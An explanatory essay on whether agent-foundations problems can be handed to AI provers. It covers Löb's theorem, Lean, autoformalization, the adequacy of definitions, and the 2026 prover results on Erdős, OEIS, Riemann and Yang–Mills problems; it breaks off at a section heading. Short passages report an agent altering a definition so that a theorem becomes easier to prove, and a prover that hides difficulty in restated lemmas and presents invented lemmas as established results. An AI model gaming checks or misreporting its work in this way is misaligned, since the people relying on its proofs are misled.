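# Whether agent-foundations questions are formal enough for AI provers to help

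## Agent foundations, formal proof and AI provers

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical accounts of what an agent is, how it should make decisions, and how far it can trust its own reasoning. People pursue it mainly to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the field's main theorists, told the interviewer Will Petillo that an agent is a system with particular goals that learns sophisticated models of its environment and uses them to make long-term plans. Humans fit that description, and so would aliens. Kosoy's research programme aims to replace this description with a formal definition and work out what follows from it.

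### Who works on it, and why with mathematics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave agent foundations its name. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a programme with six supporting papers, on subjects including decision theory, logical uncertainty (how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted) and "Vingean reflection" (reasoning about a successor too intelligent for its maker to predict each of its actions). The programme's main paper, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, got its present title in 2016, when MIRI wanted to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting. MIRI has since turned to outreach and policy because, by Kosoy's account, its staff came to believe that too little time remained to finish the theory.

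Kosoy disagreed and continued her work. Her "learning-theoretic agenda" uses the mathematics of machine learning and starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, updates on what it observes and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because some of the programs it would have to consider never halt and no general procedure can identify which ones. Kosoy regards uncomputability as only one of its defects. AIXI also assumes, for instance, that the outside world is simpler than the agent, and much of her agenda consists of repairing such assumptions.

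AIXI Labs, founded in July 2026 with grants from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the funder AISTOF, works from the same model. Its researchers describe the risks of advanced AI and possible safeguards as variants of AIXI, prove theorems about them, and hope to apply the results to agents built on language models. A loose community around these groups publishes largely on the forum LessWrong. The forum's *Agent Foundations* index lists regular work by John Wentworth, Abram Demski and Alex Altair, among others, as well as 2025 and 2026 conferences at Carnegie Mellon University.

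Most alignment research is experimental, meaning that researchers train a model, watch what it does and change the training. Kosoy gives three reasons for doing theory. A measured trend can hold for years and then break when systems enter a new regime, and without a theory nobody sees the break coming. Trial and error is a poor method when a single error could be a global catastrophe. And she thinks theory is unusually feasible here, because an algorithm is a mathematical object that people can study before anyone has run it, whereas a physicist is stuck without data. She wants experiments too, and complains that the two sides hardly talk to each other. *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a LessWrong question thread from March 2026, quotes a survey that describes the hoped-for route from theory to safety, in which researchers find the impossibility results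 and the necessary conditions for an aligned system, then use them to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on and modify themselves.

Theorems about ideal agents may not describe anything that people build. AIXI Labs concedes that its motivating claim, that reinforcement learners planning over long horizons converge toward some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, still needs a rigorous statement. A commenter on its announcement argued that engineers in practice use reward as a signal to bring out the behaviour they want, whereas AIXI solves a problem in which reward never had to signal anything. If that is right, a theorem about AIXI could be correct and still not apply to the systems that matter. Proofs about AIXI won't settle this dispute, because it is about which mathematical object to study.

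### Four problems

The Löbian obstacle concerns trust in a successor. An agent that acts only on what it can prove has difficulty justifying reliance on another agent that uses the same proof system. The agent is like a retiring accountant who wants to certify that whatever her apprentice signs off will be right, but can justify the certificate only with the methods she taught the apprentice.

Logical counterfactuals are claims about what would follow if a deterministic program gave an output that it provably does not give. For example, someone who sees a chess program castle might ask what would have happened if it had moved the queen. But the program's code already determines that it castles, so "it moves the queen" is false in the same way that 7 + 5 = 13 is false.

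An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. Anyone planning a busy week is in a mild version of this position, because planning takes up some of the week and they have to predict how tired they will be by Friday.

An agent has an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms of a model of the world that it has since replaced. For example, a shopper who resolves to eat nothing with chemicals in it, then learns that water is a chemical, has to decide what the resolution meant.

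The everyday versions of these questions rarely trouble anyone, because people get by on judgement. But a designer who wants guarantees about a machine has to specify mathematically what the right judgement is.

### Formal theories and Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of an exact language, axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof in the theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. Checking such a list requires no insight, so a machine can do it, but finding the list may require a great deal.

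Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every natural number.

PA's sentences are about numbers, but they can express claims about proofs through Kurt Gödel's method of encoding proofs as numbers. Each symbol of the language is given a code. A string of three symbols with the codes 3, 1 and 4 can then be encoded as the single number 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000, and factoring 15,000 recovers the string. A proof is a list of strings, so it can be encoded as a number in the same way. "The number n encodes a valid proof of the sentence φ" is then a complicated but precise statement about the arithmetical properties of n,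 and PA can express it.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, sets out the two notations that keep this straight. PA ⊢ φ is a claim that people make about PA from outside: a proof of φ exists. □φ is a sentence inside PA, the arithmetical sentence that some number encodes a proof of φ. Because □φ is an ordinary sentence of PA, it can appear in PA's own proofs. Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, links the two:

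If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words: if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, which makes the implication redundant. This is surprising because the implication, which means that φ is true if PA proves it, seems to be the least one could ask of a trustworthy theory. Anyone who believes that PA proves only truths accepts it for every φ, including the many sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute.

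Levine presents Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is the falsehood 0 = 1. The implication "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA could prove this implication, it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

An agent that reasons in PA faces a precise version of the accountant's problem. It would like a general guarantee that whatever its successor proves in PA is true, but by Löb's theorem, PA cannot provide one. The same theorem lets certain programs that can read each other's source code prove that they will cooperate.

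### Proof assistants, AI provers and autoformalization

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most relevant one here is Lean. In the talk *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains that people and programs may produce proofs by any means, and a small "kernel" then accepts or rejects them. The kernel is the only part that anyone has to trust. As an example, he defines an odd number as one of the form 2k + 1, so a user who wants to prove that 3 is odd must supply a suitable k. If the user offers k = 2, the kernel rejects the proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

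The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, given the definitions in the file, but it cannot check whether those definitions match what the user meant. If the user mistyped the definition of "odd" as 2k, the kernel would accept a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always odd, since the theorem is true under that definition. A reader would have to go back to the definition to notice the error.

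An AI prover is an AI system that searches for proofs or disproofs, in ordinary mathematical language or in a formal one. *From Chatbot to Proof Agent* (Stoskopf, 2026), lectures for a summer school on proof assistants, describes how an AI prover works with a proof assistant. A language model proposes a step, the proof assistant returns either a new goal or an error, and software around the model tracks the attempts and selects what to try next, for days if necessary. The model can be wrong nearly all the time, because only a proof that passes the proof assistant's check counts. For this reason, researchers regard formal proof as a remedy for the unreliability of language models (e.g. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*).

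Many users would rather pose their problem in English. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a commercial system, AxiomProver, that lets them do so. A researcher types in the problem, the system translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker goes over every step. Automatically translating ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language is called autoformalization, and it now works at very large scale. In October and November 2026 Axiom (2026), the company behind AxiomProver, announced Lean versions of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is the longest in the history of mathematics, and of the Stacks Project, a very large reference work on algebraic geometry.

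Autoformalization translates both proofs and statements, and errors in statements are riskier. The kernel rejects a badly translated proof, but it may certify a proof of a badly translated statement. Levine gives the example of a tool that returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a grant proposal on Manifund, reports that the coding agent Claude Code occasionally changed a definition so that the theorem became easier to prove. The danger is modest for famous theorems, because thousands of mathematicians know what the statement should be. Far fewer people could spot a mistake in a definition of "agent" written last month.

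### Definition, conjecture and proof

It is therefore important to distinguish three parts of "doing the maths": choosing a definition, stating a conjecture and finding a proof. Logical induction, one of the field's best-known results, shows how they differ.

Logical induction began with the informal question of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign something like probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. The definition came from an analogy with a stock market. The reasoner sets a daily price for each statement, as if it were a share, while a slow process turns up new theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing time and limited losses can make unlimited profit from its prices. This definition was needed before anyone could state and prove a mathematical claim, such as that some algorithm satisfies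 it. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proved that claim in 2016. A critic can accept their proof and still object that a guarantee about unlimited profit in the long run reveals little about whether today's prices are any good. A better prover would not help answer that objection, because it is an objection to the definition.

The Manifund proposal builds the separation into its method. Its author would write the definitions, theorem statements and conjectures by hand, along with small "sanity check" lemmas that should hold if the definitions mean what they should, and leave most of the proofs to AI systems. A tool named Comparator then confirms that the AI's solution proves exactly the statements in the human's file.

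Comparator can also accept a file in which a definition is missing, but letting the prover supply the definition doesn't ensure that it captures the intended concept. One of de Moura's slides leaves a number named "large" blank and asks for a proof that it exceeds 37. The solution sets it to 38, which meets every condition in the file, but none of those conditions test whether 38 is large in the ordinary sense. A prover asked to define "agent" or "trustworthy successor" subject to a few conditions is likely to produce some definitions that meet the conditions but miss the intended meaning.

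The question is which problems of agent foundations people can hand to AI provers as they stand, and how much anyone would learn about agents from the resulting theorems. *Math Capabilities Could Be Differentially Good For Alignment* (2026) gives one common answer, that provers will help a great deal because the field is short of mathematical skill and existing mathematics is probably rich enough to express its problems. The Manifund proposal, even though it asks for money to formalize the field, says that provers will help much less for now, because what the field mostly lacks is good definitions and conjectures.

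## What makes a question formal enough

Calling a question "formal enough" can mean any of four things. A question is expressible if someone can write it in a formal language. The written version is adequate if a theorem about it answers the original question. A family of questions is decidable if some algorithm correctly answers every question in it. A question is within reach of proof search if a prover can find a proof or disproof with the time and computing power it has. A prover can work on any expressible question, but anyone relying on the answer also needs the formal version to be adequate.

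### How the properties come apart

A question can be expressible without its formal version being adequate. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced an exact class of functions that logicians now call primitive recursive. Roughly, a program can compute these functions even if it has to settle how many times each loop will run before starting the loop. They include addition, multiplication, powers and almost everything else in everyday arithmetic, so one might hope that they are all the functions a person could calculate by following rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) recounts, Wilhelm Ackermann ended that hope in 1928 with a function that anyone can calculate by rote but that is not primitive recursive. A later, simplified version has three rules:

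A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)

A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

Working out that the Ackermann function A has the value A(2, 3) = 9 takes patience but no ingenuity. Its values grow quickly, though. A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and A(n, n) eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function of n, so A can't be primitive recursive. Anyone who had defined "calculable" as "primitive recursive" would wrongly read this correct theorem as a proof that nobody can calculate A.

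A question can also have an adequate formal version and still belong to an undecidable family. Logicians accept an exact statement of the question of whether a given formula is provable in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no algorithm answers it for every formula. (Decidability applies only to families of questions, because for a single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.) Some more limited languages do have a decision procedure, including provability logic, the language of modal agents.

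Even decidable questions may be out of reach in practice. For example, one can check whether a formula built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" is always true by writing a table with a row for every combination of true and false. Three statements need 8 rows, but 300 need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better methods handle many large formulas, but no known method is fast on all of them.

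The lack of a decision procedure for a family of questions is a poor reason to keep those questions from an AI prover. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine that goes through all possible proofs in order and so eventually finds every provable formula. If a formula has no proof, the machine runs forever, and nobody watching can tell whether to keep waiting. An AI prover is in much the same position but is far better at choosing where to look. Most of mathematics consists of questions from undecidable families, and mathematicians answer such questions all the time.

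### Why adequacy resists proof

A proof connects exact statements with each other, but whether a formal statement is adequate depends on how well it matches an inexact idea. The philosopher Howard Stein, quoted in De Benedetto's *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology* (2023), argues that the formal concept belongs to a framework and the informal one doesn't, so whether they match has to be discussed outside the framework. Turing admitted that all arguments for his own definition of computability are "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition" (reprinted in Epstein and Carnielli, *Turing and Post on Computability*, 1989).

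One can write down axioms for an informal idea and prove from them that a formal definition matches it, as logicians have done for computability. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a proof convinces only people who already accept that the axioms describe calculation correctly, and that is another unproved thesis of the same kind.

Proving that a definition is inadequate is much easier than proving that it is adequate. Ackermann needed only one function to rule out primitive recursion, and Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, cites the existence of such functions as a perfectly good theorem about an informal concept. No number of successful examples could have proved that primitive recursion was right. Philosophers and logicians have found several other ways to argue that a definition is adequate.

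### Carnap's criteria

Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one "explication". As De Benedetto explains, the person doing it first collects clear instances and non-instances of the concept, and decides which uses of the word matter for the purpose at hand. They then propose an exact replacement, which Carnap would judge by four criteria. It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve the intended uses, and exact, with precise rules for applying it. It should also be fruitful, meaning that it connects with other concepts and lets people state general laws, and as simple as the other criteria allow.

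The two concepts can be similar without covering exactly the same things. Ordinary speakers once counted whales as fish, and biologists stopped doing so because a narrower concept of fish was more useful to them. Carnap thought that several replacements could be equally good, and that looking for the single correct one was a mistake.

Carnap's work on evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes, shows why it helps to sort out the examples first. Carl Hempel had found that a few plausible principles about when data "confirm" a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap noticed that "confirm" has two meanings. Evidence E may make hypothesis H probable, so that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds some threshold. Or E may only raise the probability of H, so that P(H | E) > P(H). A medical test that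 raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% supports the diagnosis without making it likely. Some of Hempel's principles fit one meaning and some fit the other, and combining them produces the absurd result. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and Carnap did so himself in parts of his first edition. Words like "trust" and "goal" could well be ambiguous in similar ways.

Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing is lost if they disappear when people speak more exactly. That answer is reasonable for many philosophical puzzles, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants a guarantee that a machine will behave well, because the machine may misbehave however the designer defines "behave". An exact concept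 that omits the dangerous cases won't provide that guarantee, however simple and fruitful it is.

### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Georg Kreisel found a way to use mathematical proof to help show that an exact concept matches an informal one. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the method to a paper he published in 1967. It starts with an informal concept I, an exact concept S that is clearly sufficient for I, and an exact concept N that is clearly necessary for I. Then everything that is S is I, and everything that is I is N. This alone doesn't make I exact. Every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but "tall" is still vague. But if someone can also prove that everything that is N is S, then all three concepts cover exactly the same things.

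Kreisel applied this to the informal idea of a valid argument in first-order logic, where validity means that no reinterpretation of the names and predicates makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Smith goes through the steps:

- If an argument has a proof in a standard system, it is valid, because each rule of the system clearly preserves truth.
- If an argument is valid, then no reinterpretation of its terms as being about the natural numbers makes its premises true and its conclusion false.
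- If no such reinterpretation exists, the argument has a proof. This is a consequence of the completeness theorem for first-order logic.

So the valid arguments are exactly the provable ones. An AI prover could have supplied the last step, but the other steps depend on people agreeing about what "valid" means.

Smith stresses that the argument works only after people have already sharpened the concept to some extent. For example, untrained intuition doesn't settle whether it is valid to infer "the cup contains H₂O" from "the cup contains water". Kreisel's version starts from the decision that validity depends on form alone, which makes the inference invalid. The mathematician Tim Chow takes a more deflationary view in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a 2016 message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. He argues that only the reasoning about exact concepts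 is mathematical, and that anyone who wants a conclusion about the informal concept has to add a non-mathematical claim linking the two.

A squeezing argument for "agent" would need one condition that everyone accepts as sufficient for agency and another that everyone accepts as necessary. People still disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, so the concept probably needs to be clarified further in informal terms before anyone can attempt one.

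### Turing's clerk and the agreement of definitions

The most successful case for adequacy concerns effective methods, which are procedures that a person could carry out with pencil and paper and without insight. The Church–Turing thesis holds that Turing machines can compute everything that an effective method can. When Turing wrote, a "computer" was a person employed to calculate, and he asked which features of that work were essential to it.

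Turing described a person computing by writing symbols in squares on paper. He argued that the stock of symbols must be finite, because an infinite stock would include symbols too alike to tell apart. The person can take in only so many squares at a glance. His example is a paper so long that it contains a Theorem 157767733443477, a number that a reader would have to compare with another figure by figure. The person also has a finite number of relevant states of mind, and works in small steps that each change at most one symbol or move attention a limited distance. Turing then showed mathematically that a simple machine can imitate anyone who works within these limits. The claim that the limits are the right ones is not mathematical, but he broke it into parts that a reader can judge one at a time.

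Church had already proposed two other definitions. One used "λ-definability", a process of repeated substitution, and the other used a broader notion of recursive function than Skolem's. Both looked nothing like Turing's but picked out the same functions, as did Emil Post's definition and several later ones. Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, since equivalent definitions could all be wrong together. The objection is fair, but agreement between definitions is strong evidence when somebody also has a direct argument for one of them, and Turing's analysis carried so much weight because it supplied one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kurt Gödel regarded Church's proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and apparently accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's version.

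Turing added examples, proving that π, e and all real algebraic numbers (the real solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients) are computable in his sense. Post still wanted people to treat the thesis as a working hypothesis, and complained that Church had presented it as a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Smith (2010), by contrast, thinks one can informally prove the thesis by squeezing, but admits in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* that this is a minority view.

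### Whether agency is like computation

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, a LessWrong essay from August 2025, Alex Altair argues that agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a thing is made of. Once people had the right definition of computation, they could develop the theory without going back to check it against the world. They designed the first fully general programming languages before they built general-purpose computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. Altair hopes that agency will turn out the same way. Some experience is necessary, and he doubts that Archimedes could have discovered computability theory. But he thinks that people in Charles Babbage's day could have, and that researchers today have comparable experience of agents. On this view, they have enough data and need to understand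 it better by finding the right mathematical objects and proving theorems about them. Altair concedes that nobody is sure yet which objects those are.

In the longest comment under the essay, a user whose account LessWrong now lists as anonymous disputes nearly all of this. The commenter, who does not work on AI safety, argues that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. For every simple formalism that describes something real, many similar ones don't, and researchers need evidence to tell them apart. Computation may also have been unusually easy to formalize, and the commenter sees no reason to group agency with it rather than with the many intuitive notions that nobody has formalized well. The commenter adds that researchers do have something to test their theories on, since humans and current AI models both behave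 like agents in some ways and not in others.

Another user, aysja, replied with a list of concepts that people first reached by thought, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, Galileo's instantaneous velocity, Szilard's proposed resolution of Maxwell's demon, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a low success rate can be worth accepting when the successes matter so much. The critic answered that the theories on the list survived because scientists later tested them and threw out the mistaken ones.

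These two positions are compatible. The list is good evidence that thought can produce the right concept, but the critic is asking how anyone finds out that the concept is right. Altair accepts that a theory of agency will have to make contact with reality, and worries constantly about whether its assumptions are realistic, but says of such a theory, "I don't even have one yet". Another commenter in the LessWrong thread gave a small example of such contact. The commenter had predicted that language models, without special training, would approximate AIXI's idealized predictor reasonably well, and reported that the models apparently do, but called the connection very loose.

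The history of computability supports both sides. Altair's essay describes Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers, but other commenters pointed out that he wrote his 1936 paper to settle a problem in pure mathematics. Either way, he needed no experiments. But Gödel said in 1946 that computability was the first interesting notion of its kind to receive a definition that didn't depend on the choice of formal system. Provability, which is central to the Löbian obstacle, does depend on that choice. So such definitions are rare even for the concepts of logic. If people started from different ideas of what an agent is and arrived at equivalent definitions, that would be one sign that agency can be defined as computability was. AI provers could help check whether the definitions are equivalent.

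### A checklist

A problem is ready for a prover when people agree on its statement and an answer can be checked in a finite number of steps. Test cases and an argument that the statement adequately captures the intended question help people judge how useful the answer will be.

1. An agreed statement: have the people who care about the problem written it in a formal language, and do they accept the same version, or versions that they can prove equivalent?
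2. Agreed test cases: are there examples whose answers people had settled before they saw the definition, so that the definition can fail? Ackermann's function was such a test for primitive recursion.
3. An adequacy argument: is there a reason beyond the examples to expect that a theorem would answer the informal question, such as a squeezing argument or an analysis like Turing's?
4. A finite check: can a machine confirm a proposed answer in a finite number of steps? It can if the answer is a formal proof or a counterexample small enough to compute.

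## What AI provers have solved and what they were given

In 2026 AI provers settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. The provers nearly always started from questions that mathematicians had stated years or decades earlier, using definitions the field already accepted. The year's results are therefore good evidence of how well AI systems find proofs, but they offer very little evidence of how well those systems choose definitions.

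### How a prover works with a checker

AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, is a good example because they describe it in detail. The user supplies a Lean file with some definitions and the theorem to prove. Where the proof should go, the file has the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a temporary stand-in for a missing proof. The user also marks which parts of the file the system may edit. The simplest version of the system then runs a loop:

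1. A language model thinks about the problem in ordinary language and edits the file, often by splitting the theorem into smaller lemmas whose proofs are still "sorry".
2. Lean checks the file. If it finds an error, the model reads the error message and tries again.
3. If a "sorry" remains when the session ends, the model adds a note about what it learned, and the next session starts from the annotated file.
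4. Once no "sorry" remains, a separate validator confirms that the proof compiles and that the model hasn't tampered with the theorem's statement.

Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate a more elaborate version with Problem 125 from the catalogue of more than 1,200 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators left open. The problem uses two lists. The first contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and the second contains the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). Adding one number from each list can produce everything from 0 to 61, but not 62 or 63, because the small members of the two lists add up to at most 40 + 21 = 61, and the next members are 81 and 64. The problem asks whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets.

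The file left the answer, true or false, blank. After five minutes of reasoning, the model chose "false" and sketched a proof with four lemmas. It passed the lemmas to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system trained specifically to write Lean proofs, which proved three of them. The model then broke the fourth into smaller lemmas. One was that some powers of 3 and 4 are close to each other in ratio, and another was about the gaps between sums near those powers. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained, answering a question open since 1996.

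Because the system could choose either answer, it didn't matter that the hopeful guess was wrong. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a later benchmark of Erdős problems, also accepts a proof that a conjecture is false.

### A test on hundreds of open problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their system on all 353 Erdős statements then in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open collection of unsolved problems written in Lean. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The nine belong to seven numbered problems, and two are variants of the main question. After each success, experts on the team confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture. That cost excludes the 344 failed searches, and finding out which problems were tractable was itself a large expense.

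A second test used 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences such as the primes. People had stated these conjectures in ordinary mathematical language, and the language model Gemini translated them into Lean. To catch bad translations, the team required the prover to first show that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the listed sequence. The prover proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly translated and previously unproved. *OEIS Open* (2026) has since turned the full set into a benchmark, with a standard spending limit of $50 per conjecture.

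The team had used an elaborate design for these runs. Several copies of the loop shared a pool of partial proofs and could also call AlphaProof. A cheaper model compared the partial proofs and gave them chess-style ratings, which guided which ones the copies worked on next. The team then reran the nine solved Erdős problems with simpler designs, and the basic loop, without the pool or AlphaProof, solved all nine. Compared with the basic loop, the elaborate design cost between a half and a fifth as much on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, nor did the basic loop with smaller language models.

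Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that the basic loop works mainly because general language models have improved and because Lean's feedback helps them correct their reasoning. That seems right, but the comparison covers only problems that the elaborate design had already solved, so it doesn't show whether the basic loop would have solved others.

When the prover failed, it often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. It also made up some lemmas and left them unproved, describing them as established results. A tired reader might miss either problem in an ordinary proof, but in Lean the unproved lemmas are marked with "sorry".

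The success rates of 2.5% and 9% come from tests in May and are a poor guide to what provers can do at the end of 2026, because the systems have improved quickly. The successes were concentrated in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, is well developed, and that pattern may last longer than the rates. For its formalization leaderboard, the Lean project asks for problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. Researchers in a field whose basic concepts aren't in Mathlib have to write those definitions first.

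### Famous conjectures

Meanwhile, the larger laboratories were working on much harder problems. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI disproved this conjecture (*Turing Agent*, 2026).

Another counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns functions that use polynomial formulas to turn several complex numbers into equally many complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant, a tool from calculus, tests whether such a function can be undone near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then other polynomial formulas undo the whole function. Checking a counterexample is routine. One calculates the determinant and then confirms that two different inputs give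 the same output, so nothing could undo the function. However, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that experts care mostly about the case with two variables, which is still open.

On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, with Lean proofs of all ten (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs*, 2026). OpenAI also proved a theorem about quantum parallel repetition, in which two players who share entangled particles play many copies of a game at once. It proved that their chance of winning every copy shrinks exponentially as the number of copies grows. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls proving a weaker result in 2016 and leaving this one open. About a month before OpenAI's proof appeared, Yuen tried using GPT-5.5 to prove it, without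 much progress.

In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute published official statements in 2000. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September, a week before the announcement, and describes a dispute over whether the work drew on outside mathematicians' unpublished research. When the paper and its Lean version came out, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that they supported a narrower result than the one announced, and that OpenAI would not claim the prize.

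OpenAI released many more results on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, counts 722 papers in the release. About 290 theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" might have assumed it did.

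The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof made with Anthropic's model Claude, along with a four-page note that *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely connected with the distribution of primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. Mathlib already had a definition of the zeta function and a few-line statement of the hypothesis, so mathematicians could easily compare the formal claim with the one they knew.

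In all these cases, mathematicians had already posed the question and could recognize an answer. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI work on open problems, suggests that this is typical. It looks closely at 50 problems, 14 of them connected with Erdős, and gives the year each was proposed.

AI systems sometimes helped formulate the question too. Tsoukalas and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated variation and selection, to help formulate two variants of an old conjecture about reconstructing graphs from their parts. Their prover proved one of the variants, as well as a conjecture that the conjecture-generating program Graffiti produced in 1996. Both cases used the established definitions of graph theory, so the systems generated new statements without having to define the objects involved.

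### Yang–Mills theory and the right theorem

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory shows how much can remain to be judged after a proof has passed the checker. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first theory of this type in 1954, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts, and physicists now use quantum versions to describe nuclear forces. They can calculate with these theories very successfully, but nobody had proved that a mathematical object with all the required properties exists in four dimensions. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it does. (The Millennium Prize problem also asks for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", a smallest possible energy above that of empty space, and that part is still open.)

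OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. The informal proof alone ran to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). The committee concentrated first on the Lean version and spent little effort looking for wrong steps. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in a 3 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal and informal versions agreed.

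Douglas and colleagues reported their conclusions on 25 November. They wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

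In a simpler example, a theorem might correctly state that some theory obeys all the general axioms physicists expect of any reasonable quantum field theory. A theory of particles that never interact obeys those axioms too. To be about Yang–Mills theory, the theorem needs further conditions that rule out such theories, and Lean can't detect that those conditions are missing.

The committee was unusually well qualified to supply the missing conditions because physicists have studied these theories for seventy years and know many properties that the right object must have. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had also written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten. Even so, the first formal theorem was too weak, and experts took weeks to judge the submission. Agent foundations has no comparable set of agreed facts about agents that a committee could turn into tests.

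The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. This matters for fairness and for measuring what the AI did, because people had already developed some of the mathematics the model needed, so it had more to start from than a problem statement.

Critics had objected to the committee's decision to keep the material private during the review. Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay because it would let readers receive a proof with an explanation of what it establishes. But they thought the physics community should set such a policy, and in the meantime they released everything they had, labelling the unchecked items as unassessed.

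### Formalizing theorems that people had already proved

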